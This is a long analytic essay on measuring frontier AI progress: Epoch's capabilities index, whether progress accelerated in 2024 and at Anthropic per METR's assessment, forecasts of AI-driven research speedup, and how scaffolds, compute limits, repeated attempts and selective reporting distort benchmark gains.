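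Epoch AI publishes separate indices for software, maths and cybersecurity alongside its general index. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, the software and maths versions keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimate each model's ability using only the tests in that domain. Epoch then scales the results so that every domain rises at the same overall pace as the general index. The indices can therefore show that Astra is relatively strong in maths, but not whether maths is improving faster than software. Epoch acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low general score even if it is excellent in its own field.

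What a general index measures depends on which benchmarks it includes. Of the five benchmarks Epoch ran itself for the 2025 paper, three tested maths, one coding and one science. The general index still contains almost no cybersecurity, so Epoch had to add 34 benchmarks to build its cyber version. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) warns that developers have deliberately targeted programming and maths, where software can easily check the answers. Progress in other kinds of work may be slower than the index suggests.

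Weighting is a related problem. Splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double its influence on the fit without adding any questions. Including several similar maths tests can have much the same effect. In *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI says it looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. At launch, it also planned to let users pick their own subset. In response to the worry that developers report only flattering scores, Epoch points to its own tests and to independent leaderboards, which publish results good or bad. It has no such remedy for models that developers have optimised for particular benchmarks, and accepts that the index will overrate some of them.

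The scale also has no natural unit. Epoch describes it as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis objects in *General capability* that the size of each step comes from the modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't really the same gain as going from 115 to 130. The objection is mathematically sound, because replacing each ability θ with 2^(θ/5) and adjusting the formula to match would give exactly the same predicted benchmark scores but turn a model line's steady rise into an exponential one. Epoch concedes part of this, saying that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. The order of the models doesn't depend on the choice of scale.

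The index relies on extrapolation at the top of the scale. A perfect score sets a minimum for a model's ability but no maximum, so the newest models' positions depend mostly on the few benchmarks they have not yet mastered, whose difficulty is also the least certain. If the best model scores 5% on a new test, a slope of 0.1 puts the test's difficulty 29 points above that model, while a slope of 0.2 puts it 15 points above. It is hard to tell from the data which slope is right until stronger models reach the steep part of the curve. Ho and colleagues suspected that their fit overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Results from later models will correct such errors.

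## Has progress sped up?

People have made two separate claims that progress has sped up. One is about the whole field in 2024 and is based on public scores. The other is about Anthropic since late 2025, and most of the evidence for it is confidential.

### The bend in 2024

Epoch AI found that the record score on its capabilities index rose by 15.5 points a year after 8 April 2024, 1.85 times as fast as the 8.3 points a year before. It took the 17 models that set a new record, out of 149 from December 2021 to December 2025, and fitted two connected straight lines to their scores. It tried 5,000 dates for the change in slope, and that date fitted best. METR's time horizons showed a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

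Seventeen data points are too few to estimate the size or date of the speed-up precisely. When Epoch resampled the data, the middle 90% of estimates ran from 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up factor and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Two lines scored better than one in 80% or 90% of the resamples, depending on how heavily the test penalised extra parameters. Epoch did not try a smooth curve that steepens gradually, so the analysis left open whether any speed-up was sudden or gradual.

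That range of dates also ends before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. This conflicts with the usual explanation, since Epoch links the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. The mismatch probably arises because the lines are required to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a steeper slope, lines that cannot jump have to bend early to reach the higher scores in time.

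In a later study (April 2026) that allowed for a jump, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several maths benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Can jump, change or both |
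| Line with an optional bend | One line, or two that meet | Constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises by less and less |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises in a way that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

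A flexible curve can follow noise in old data, so Epoch judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the early models, measured its error on later ones, then added one more data point and repeated this. Epoch had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their error over the following six months. It also checked whether the ranking changed when it dropped parts of the data, to see how much the result depended on a few models.

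It prepared the data in four ways. The first version kept only models that set a record. The second kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The third used the best score available on each day, and the fourth connected successive records with straight lines.

The fourth version removes an effect of release frequency. Developers keep improving their models between releases, but the public record doesn't change. A developer that gains 14 points a year and releases every six months is on average 3.5 points ahead of its public record. With monthly releases, the gap shrinks to 0.6 points. Switching to monthly releases would therefore make progress look temporarily faster, even if the underlying pace stayed the same.

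The main findings held in all four versions. The ECI, the time horizons and the maths index all showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. The reasoning split, a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep, forecast best across the three measures. Several of the accelerating curves also did well on any single measure, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. It also could not isolate the cause, because developers began to use more computation to run their models and made heavier use of reinforcement learning over the same few months.

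WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line forecast its scores best. Models tested on it get five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools, a set-up that Epoch suggests recent training has not focused on. The data included only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real acceleration. Still, the exception fits Epoch's caution that progress may not have sped up as much outside easily checked fields like programming and maths.

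Epoch AI's September 2026 update of the ECI trend found that reasoning models had raised the record by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The trend lines fitted to the two groups are about 4.7 points apart at o1-preview's release date, or nearly nine months of progress at the older pace of non-reasoning models.

After that jump, the record rose in a straight line. Fable 5, which set the last record in the data in June 2026, was only half a point above that line. On this evidence, the whole field's pace more than doubled in 2024 and then stayed the same for nearly two years, which counts against the view that it sped up again in late 2025.

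### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The claim about Anthropic comes from METR's assessment of November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

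The main public figure comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only statistical error under one method. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

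Adding other developers' models brought the figure down to 1.4, and Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores are a poor guide to how much Anthropic's models have improved.

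METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Scripps News, opens by reporting that the company is developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, but the opening omits the restriction to well-specified tasks. METR is uncertain how ability on those tasks relates to wider real-world ability. It also notes that more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks are saturated.

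METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the start of the acceleration in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence on the cause. The AI mostly assists people. Anthropic's models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own, although researchers described "signs of life".

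Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it redacted the material because it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to read it.

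The judgement of "about twice" deserves more weight than the AECI figure alone would justify, because METR saw more than it could publish, but less weight than a result that outsiders can reproduce. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report shows that redaction hid some of the company's uncertainty about how much AI had sped up its research. Publicly, Anthropic had described a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated this and reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's products. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low,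 but also found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". METR still agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low.

### One jump or a steeper slope?

Claude Mythos Preview arrived in early April 2026, about halfway through the year METR measured. Anthropic placed it 5.8 AECI points above the trend of its earlier models, which had risen by 13.6 points a year. A single jump like that tilts a fitted line even if nothing else changes. When releases are spread evenly over T years, a jump of J points that comes a fraction f of the way through adds roughly this much to the fitted slope:

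extra slope = 6f(1 − f) · J / T

With J at 5.8, f at one half and T at one year, the extra slope is 8.7 points a year. The fitted line would rise by 22.3 points a year instead of 13.6, so progress would look 1.6 times as fast, even though the models improved at the old rate before and after the jump. This overestimate shrinks as data accumulates. With a second year at the old rate, the fitted slope would fall to 16.9 points a year, or 1.2 times the old one.

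There were good reasons to suspect a one-time jump. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous top model, which suggests a much larger model, and a developer that trains an unusually large model gets some of its future progress early. Anthropic attributed the improvement to human work and gave no details. Opus 4.7, released later in April, was only 1.0 point above the old trend. If faster research throughout the company had produced Mythos, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too.

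METR's answer relies on models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change in pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The unreleased models don't fit that pattern, because they kept improving faster than the old rate after the jump. Including them raised the estimate to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in the report Anthropic published with a recent Haiku model. If there had been only a single jump, the estimate should have fallen by then.

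The two readings can also be combined. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) had Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph with different trend lines. A trend line that jumped at Mythos and was then 1.63 times as steep as before matched the points well. The factor became 1.69 when dprkay delayed the change of slope until ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to use it.

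An amateur drew these lines on a published chart, but they show that little disagreement remains. In both versions, Anthropic is improving much faster than before. METR's figure of 1.9 probably includes some of the jump, and the sustained change may be closer to 1.6 or 1.7. There are also fewer independent points after April than there appear to be. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and dprkay takes each pair to be two versions of the same pre-trained model.

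In dprkay's analysis, Anthropic's recent scores excluding the Mythos models rose by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. At those rates, the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the Mythos models, so at least one of the rates has to change. Part of the Opus rise may be catching up, since Anthropic can train its smaller models on the output of Mythos. If Opus models benefited from Mythos only after a delay, Opus 4.7's ordinary score in April is weaker evidence against an acceleration.

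### What else could explain it?

Training compute is the most obvious alternative explanation to AI assistance. Developers use more of it every year, and more compute makes better models. But steady growth in compute produces steady progress, so compute could explain a steeper slope only if its growth had sped up, and METR is confident that it had not. It is less clear that this rules out compute as the cause of the jump. dprkay notes that Mythos Preview could have been on the long-run compute trend while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it. The gap between them would then be partly due to how Anthropic divided its computing power.

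Hiring is another possible explanation. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. Another researcher's quoted answer reads, in full, "My favored interpretation: [redacted non-AI factor]".

Anthropic's faster progress since late 2025 might come from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, adopted a year after its competitors, rather than from coding agents. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. OpenAI's models began improving faster and took the lead, so they set the pace of the whole frontier, while Anthropic's pace hardly changed. Anthropic then sped up by about the same amount in late 2025. If coding agents had added a second doubling on top of the first, the frontier would be moving at four times its original pace,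 but it isn't, and each company has doubled its pace only once.

The table is a rough check based on Epoch's September data, with GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 added. It uses only the first and last model in each period.

| Developer and period | First model | Last model | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mar 2023 – Aug 2024 | GPT-4 (126.2) | GPT-4o (129.1) | 2 |
| OpenAI, Dec 2024 – Dec 2025 | o1 (142.7) | GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1) | 13 |
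| OpenAI, Dec 2025 – Sep 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1) | GPT-6 Astra (166) | 15 |
| Anthropic, Feb 2024 – Oct 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (126.5) | Second Claude 3.5 Sonnet (134.3) | 12 |
| Anthropic, Oct 2024 – Sep 2025 | Second Claude 3.5 Sonnet (134.3) | Sonnet 4.5 (146.9) | 13 |
| Anthropic, Sep 2025 – Jun 2026 | Sonnet 4.5 (146.9) | Fable 5 (162.5) | 22 |
| Anthropic, Sep 2025 – May 2026 | Sonnet 4.5 (146.9) | Opus 4.8 (157.7) | 16 |

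The results match the pattern nostalgebraist describes, in which OpenAI changed pace in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. The numbers are rough, especially for OpenAI's first period, because GPT-4's score has an interval more than nine points wide. Anthropic's recent pace could be anywhere from 16 to 30 points a year, based on the ends of the two models' intervals. The last two rows show the jump problem in public data. Stopping at Opus 4.8, released twelve days before Fable 5, reduces Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.3.

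OpenAI's figures for 2026 don't fit easily with the idea that AI assistance alone speeds up progress. OpenAI's staff also use coding agents heavily, yet the company's pace on the index has risen only from 13 points a year to 15. Either Anthropic gets far more from its agents, or something particular to Anthropic explains much of its acceleration.

The late-reasoning theory does not easily explain why Anthropic's pace stayed the same for at least seven months after the February 2025 release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch classes as a reasoning model. Supporters can reply that the first reasoning model is a small step and that the scale of the training matters. They may be right, but only the redacted evidence could settle the question, and METR, which saw that evidence, still credited AI with most of the speedup.

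The growth rate of a combined total can also change when no company's growth rate has changed. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. Frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the total's growth rate moved closer to Anthropic's.

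### How have forecasts fared?

Dated forecasts are a useful check because nobody can adjust them after seeing the results. In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon at the end of 2026, starting from METR's estimate at the time of 4.8 hours for Opus 4.5. That implied a doubling about every 170 days, very close to METR's trend at the time. Opus 4.6, released within three weeks of the forecast, was well above that path, and by early March Cotra had abandoned the forecast.

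GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours in September passed the original figure almost four months early. It was also above METR's revised trend, which gives about 24 hours for the day Astra came out, based on doubling every 131 days from the later estimate of 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5. The difference is less than one doubling, and a new task set and the uncertainty in the Opus 4.5 estimate could explain it. Passing the original figure early is therefore good evidence that progress was faster than people believed in January, but weaker evidence that it sped up afterwards.

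Others expected a smaller speed-up than METR found. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR said that a figure as low as 1.3 would not surprise it, so Greenblatt's forecast may still prove nearly right. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people found METR's result surprising.

Extrapolating from Mythos produced errors in the other direction. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* started from Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours and estimated 87 hours for Mythos Preview. It cited as support Anthropic's report that the model had completed two of three research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. METR could establish only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. But five months later, GPT-6 Astra, which scores higher on the ECI than Fable 5, had a horizon of about 40 hours, so 87 was probably too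 high. Cotra's revised forecast of more than 100 hours by the end of the year looks more reasonable. At the reported doubling time of 3.6 months, Astra's 40 hours would become about 85 by then.

Epoch's straight-line trend gives the clearest prediction for the field as a whole. From data collected on 1 September, Epoch projected a record of 165.3 points for 3 September, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166. For 9 November, the trend gives about 168, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2, released that day, scored 174, at the top of the interval and about five months ahead of the trend. Because Epoch recalculates old scores, a point or two of the gap may come from changes in the scale. One score doesn't prove that the pace has changed, but this is the first public sign that the acceleration at Anthropic may be speeding up progress across the whole frontier.

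### How much faster would researchers have to work?

Cotra, who took no part in METR's assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, argues that a doubling of progress implies a much larger speed-up of the people doing the research. The argument starts from two sources of better models: more training compute and better methods. Better methods act as a multiplier on compute, so the two growth rates add up. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, c, and methods used to improve at rate m, then doubling the total requires methods to improve k times as fast:

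c + k·m = 2(c + m), so that k = 2 + c/m

If compute previously contributed a third of all progress, k is 2.5, and if it contributed half, k is 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are uncertain.

Better methods need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that output grows with the square root of each. Doubling output with the same experimental compute therefore takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes an ever larger boost from AI. Cotra estimates that after several months the boost needed reaches about ten times, as if each researcher did ten days' work every day. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a boost of about twelve times.

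Those reports are weak evidence. In July a researcher writing for METR (2026) listed reasons why the amount of code people produce exaggerates what they achieve. AI-written code may be more than twice as long as human code that does the same thing. AI may also speed people up more than twentyfold on code that nobody would have bothered to write before and that is worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had said there was extremely limited evidence on how much Mythos had accelerated research.

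Estimates of the boost needed for a doubling also differ, but by less than it appears. The METR researcher guessed that a boost of about 3.5 times would double the output of research and development, while Redwood Research read a forecasting group's model as requiring about 8 times to double overall progress. The lower figure is for an easier target, which leaves out the contribution of growing compute. Under Cotra's square-root rule, doubling research output alone takes a boost of four times, close to the researcher's guess. The required boost depends mainly on the weight given to labour. If labour counted for 70% instead of 50%, making methods improve 2.5 times as fast would take a boost of 3.7 times instead of 6.3.

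The required tenfold boost is hard to reach. A researcher who still spends a tenth of the week on work that AI does not speed up can't exceed it, however fast the rest becomes. Such a large boost also fits poorly with METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important work on its own. Labour may matter more than Cotra assumes, or more of Anthropic's acceleration may have come from something other than AI.

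Cotra's boldest assumption is that the acceleration will reinforce itself. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides this loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson thinks recent experience greatly strengthens the first link, because a moderate rise in the index seems to have brought a large rise in useful labour. A doubling of pace without a matching rise in compute is also evidence against the strictest view of bottlenecks, in which extra labour achieves almost nothing without more experiments.

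But a shortage of compute could still slow progress later, which Davidson always found more plausible than an earlier slowdown. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, in which case better methods would have to wait for bigger training runs. METR reportedly saw no bottleneck ahead, though Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. Davidson concludes that AI will probably automate its own research sooner than he had expected, but he is only moderately more inclined to think that runaway progress will follow.

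Some of the other inputs can't keep growing at their recent pace. dprkay estimates from an OpenAI chart that AI spending for one of the company's heavier-using researchers doubled in five weeks last summer, to about $7,500 a day at list prices. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, the company can afford only a few more doublings. Reinforcement learning may already take up so much of the training budget that its share can't double again.

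The data cannot yet show whether the acceleration is compounding. A one-time increase in pace and a feedback loop would both produce a bend in late 2025, but only a feedback loop would keep making the slope steeper. If the pace doubled once and then held, AECI scores would rise by about 29 points over the next year, and if it is compounding, they would rise by more. Distinguishing the two requires reliable measurements of the slope in each of several successive periods, and Anthropic's new pace has lasted for only one.

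## How much of a gain depends on how the test was run and reported?

Suppose a model solves 70% of a benchmark's 500 tasks and its successor solves 73%. A score p on n tasks has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 2 points for each model. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the 3-point difference is √(2.05² + 1.99²), or about 2.9 points. The 95% interval for the gain runs from −2.6 to 8.6 points, so the new model could easily be no better than the old one.

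But both models attempted the same tasks, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing them task by task. Tasks that both models solve, or both fail, don't help to show which one is better. Suppose the new model solves b tasks that the old one fails, and fails c tasks that the old one solves. Then

gain = (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

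If b is 60 and c is 45, the gain is 3 points and its standard error is 2.0. If b is 25 and c is 10, the gain is still 3 points but the standard error is 1.2, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in a hundred comparisons. The first case is more typical. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared over a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the paired error is usually about as large as the error in one model's score. Pairing therefore removes nearly a third of the error, which is not enough to distinguish a 3-point gain on 500 tasks from chance.

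Repeating the runs helps too, because an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The variation persisted even at a sampling temperature of zero, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then tried different solutions.

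Miller calculates that if the chance of success varies evenly across tasks from 0 to 100%, running each task twice instead of once cuts the variance of a score by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which tasks are in the test. When two models are closely related, nearly all the noise in the difference between their scores can come from the runs. Wang compared two versions of a model trained from the same starting point. Pairing their results by task put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, and averaging over five successive stages of training raised it to 3.5.

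All these formulas assume that the tasks are unrelated. Miller found that when several questions are about the same passage of text, the true standard error can be three times the simple estimate. SWE-bench's tasks come from only 12 projects, so its real margins of error are probably wider than those above.

### Smaller steps, the same error

Frequent releases make the problem worse because each one adds less. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a developer that releases every 120 days gains about 4.6 points per release, and one that releases every 60 days gains about 2.3. The 90% interval for a recent top model extends about 3 points either way. If the errors in two such scores are independent, their difference has a margin of about 4.2 points either way. The 4.6-point gain barely exceeds that margin, and the 2.3-point gain is well within it.

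Claude Opus 4.8 came out 42 days after Opus 4.7. Epoch AI scores Opus 4.8 at 157.7 and Opus 4.7 at 155.9, with intervals that overlap by about two points. The 1.8-point gain is close to what the trend predicts for six weeks, but on its own it is weak evidence of improvement. The gain over Opus 4, which was released a year earlier and scores 143.0, is much clearer at almost 15 points.

### The scaffold

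Repeating a test doesn't remove errors that come from testing two models in different conditions. The best-studied condition is the scaffold. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified and ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds each. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling.

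The first two models solved at least 95% of the 642 tasks with every scaffold, so their scores could differ little between scaffolds. On the 51 hardest tasks, Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45 depending on the scaffold, and Inkling solved between 21 (41%) and 32 (63%).

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Depending on the scaffold, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored between 48% and 50%, and MiniMax M2.5 between 38% and 46%. With so few tasks, even the 8-point gap could be due to chance. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, cites practitioners' reports that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, had scores that differed by 4 to 10 points between standardised and custom scaffolds.

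One of the scaffolds Dan and colleagues used, mini-swe-agent, gives the model a single command-line tool and stops any command after 30 seconds. OpenCode has no such time limit and adds tools for reading, searching and editing files. Switching to OpenCode raised scores by 0.2 to 1.7 points. More tools do not reliably help, though, since Pi has similar extra tools and lowered Inkling's score by 5.8 points. Internet access also matters because agents can use it to look up published fixes.

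### Thinking time, limits and attempts

The effect of reasoning effort varies from model to model. On Epoch AI's index, o3-pro, a version of o3 that thinks for longer, scores less than half a point above o3. In an early version of the index, the largest thinking budget raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 3 points, as much as the whole field now gains in 11 weeks. Testers can't always control this setting. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Epoch AI notes that some agent tools hold the effort at a fixed level or adjust it themselves, in ways an evaluator can't see or correct.

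The computer an agent works on also affects its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. Its system was shutting down any task that exceeded the recommended memory, even briefly. Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold at six levels of computing resources, and the score rose by 6 points between the strictest limit and no limit.

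Allowing up to three times the recommended resources mostly prevented crashes and barely changed the score, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. With more than that, agents could use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages, and solved more tasks. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.5 points.

Time limits can also lower scores. Dan and colleagues gave each run 50 minutes, and 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 642 runs reached the limit. In 65 of those, the unfinished work passed the tests anyway, so a longer limit could have added at most 2 points. The limits were tighter in Vats and Golev's experiment. In one scaffold, 15 of MiniMax M2.5's 50 runs failed because they ran out of time or turns, although some would have failed even with more time or turns.

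The number of attempts has a larger effect than most of these settings. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, a small coding model, solved 34.4% of tasks on average in a single attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. Sampling temperature is rarely reported with a headline score, but lowering it from 1 to 0 cut this model's score by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other.

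### Score against cost

A developer can often raise a score by spending more on each task. Imagine an old model that solves 60% of tasks at $1 each, 66% at $2 and 70% at $4, depending on its effort setting. A successor that solves 72% at $8 may be no better, since extrapolating the old model's scores to $8 gives about the same result. If the successor solves 72% at $2, it is clearly an improvement. A better model has a higher curve on a plot of score against cost, but a single score gives only one point on that curve. Developers therefore have to report results for at least a few effort settings to show whether a gain came from a better model or from more spending.

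A higher score at a higher cost may still be a real gain, for example if the old model stays at 70% however much a user spends and the new one reaches 76% at $8 per task. Whether the new model is worth buying depends on what a failure costs. If a person has to step in after each failure, at $100 a time, going from 70% to 76% saves $6 per task for $4 of extra computing, whereas going from 70% to 72% saves only $2.

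Progress can also consist entirely of lower cost. Claude Opus 5 costs half as much as Fable 5 and scores only 0.9 points lower on Epoch's index. It would not appear on a chart of record scores, though it is a clear advance when scores are plotted against cost.

Vats and Golev made this kind of plot for scaffolds, and token use differed far more than scores did. With the scaffold Goose, Qwen used about 28,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) per solved task. With OpenCode, it used about 1.1 million per solved task and solved only one more of the 50 tasks. Part of this fortyfold gap may come from how each scaffold counts tokens. OpenCode's totals also include text that providers had already stored and usually charge less for, so the difference in dollars is probably smaller.

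Failing runs use a disproportionate share of any extra budget. In Dan and colleagues' experiment, the median failed run generated 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the median successful one.

### What launch announcements leave open

Developers choose which results to announce, and that choice alone can create an apparent gain. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as its predecessor, and its developer tests it on ten benchmarks where each measured gain has a standard error of 2 points. If the developer announces only the five best results, the average announced gain will be about 1.5 points.

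A developer may also have good reasons to drop a benchmark. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in 2026, and in July it estimated that about 30% of the tasks in the original SWE-Bench Pro were broken. Readers can't tell from the announcement alone whether a developer dropped a test because it was flawed or because the result was disappointing.

A benchmark can also change while keeping its name. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks and repaired them for version 2.1. Across 19 agents, scores rose by up to 12 points, although the ranking hardly changed. A chart comparing an old model's score on 2.0 with a new model's score on 2.1 could therefore show a large gain even if the new model were no better.

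Announcements often compare models that ran in different scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collected results that show how much this can affect the comparison. The table gives SWE-bench Verified scores for two Claude models released 87 days apart in 2025. The first column has the developer's own figures, and the other two have results from open-source scaffolds.

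| | Anthropic's scaffold | SWE-agent with tools | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.7% | 63.2% | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 72.4% | 64.9% |
| Gain in points | 9.0 | 9.2 | 12.1 |

The announced gain of 9 points held up in both open scaffolds. But if Anthropic had run Sonnet 4 in its own scaffold and taken the older model's result from mini-SWE-agent, the gain would have been 19.9 points. If it had swapped the scaffolds, the gain would have been 1.2 points. Different scaffolds can also distort the comparison when a developer compares its own score with a rival's from a public leaderboard.

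The improvement was also narrower than the headline suggested. Sonnet 4 was a substantial advance at fixing code, but it showed little sign of one in general ability. The two models score 141.8 and 142.3 on Epoch's index, whereas a gain of about 3 points would have matched the trend over that time.

GPT-6 Astra, a more recent case, came out 56 days after GPT-5.6 Sol and is about 5 points ahead of it on Epoch's index, more than twice what the trend predicts. Dan and colleagues tested both models in OpenAI's Codex, where Sol scored 95.5% and Astra scored 96.9%, with overlapping intervals. On the 51 hardest tasks, Sol solved 42 and Astra solved 46, a difference that could be chance. Sol also ran at a higher effort setting, which may have hidden part of Astra's advantage. Independent results support a large general improvement, but the full set of coding tasks was too easy to confirm it, and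 the hardest tasks were too few.

### Private testing on a chat leaderboard

Developers can also select among models before any announcement. On the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, users vote on which of two anonymous answers is better, and a statistical model turns the votes into a score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these comparisons in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that some companies could test many unreleased models privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 in the month before it launched Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Many of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

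Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result, as it does when Epoch uses a model's strongest setting. If the models are equally good and each score has a standard error of s, the best of two scores is on average 0.56s too high, the best of ten 1.5s and the best of 27 about 2s. In a test of this effect, the same Cohere model was submitted twice under different names and scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between the two entries. The confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points, so the best score from 27 identical models would be on average about 22 points too high.

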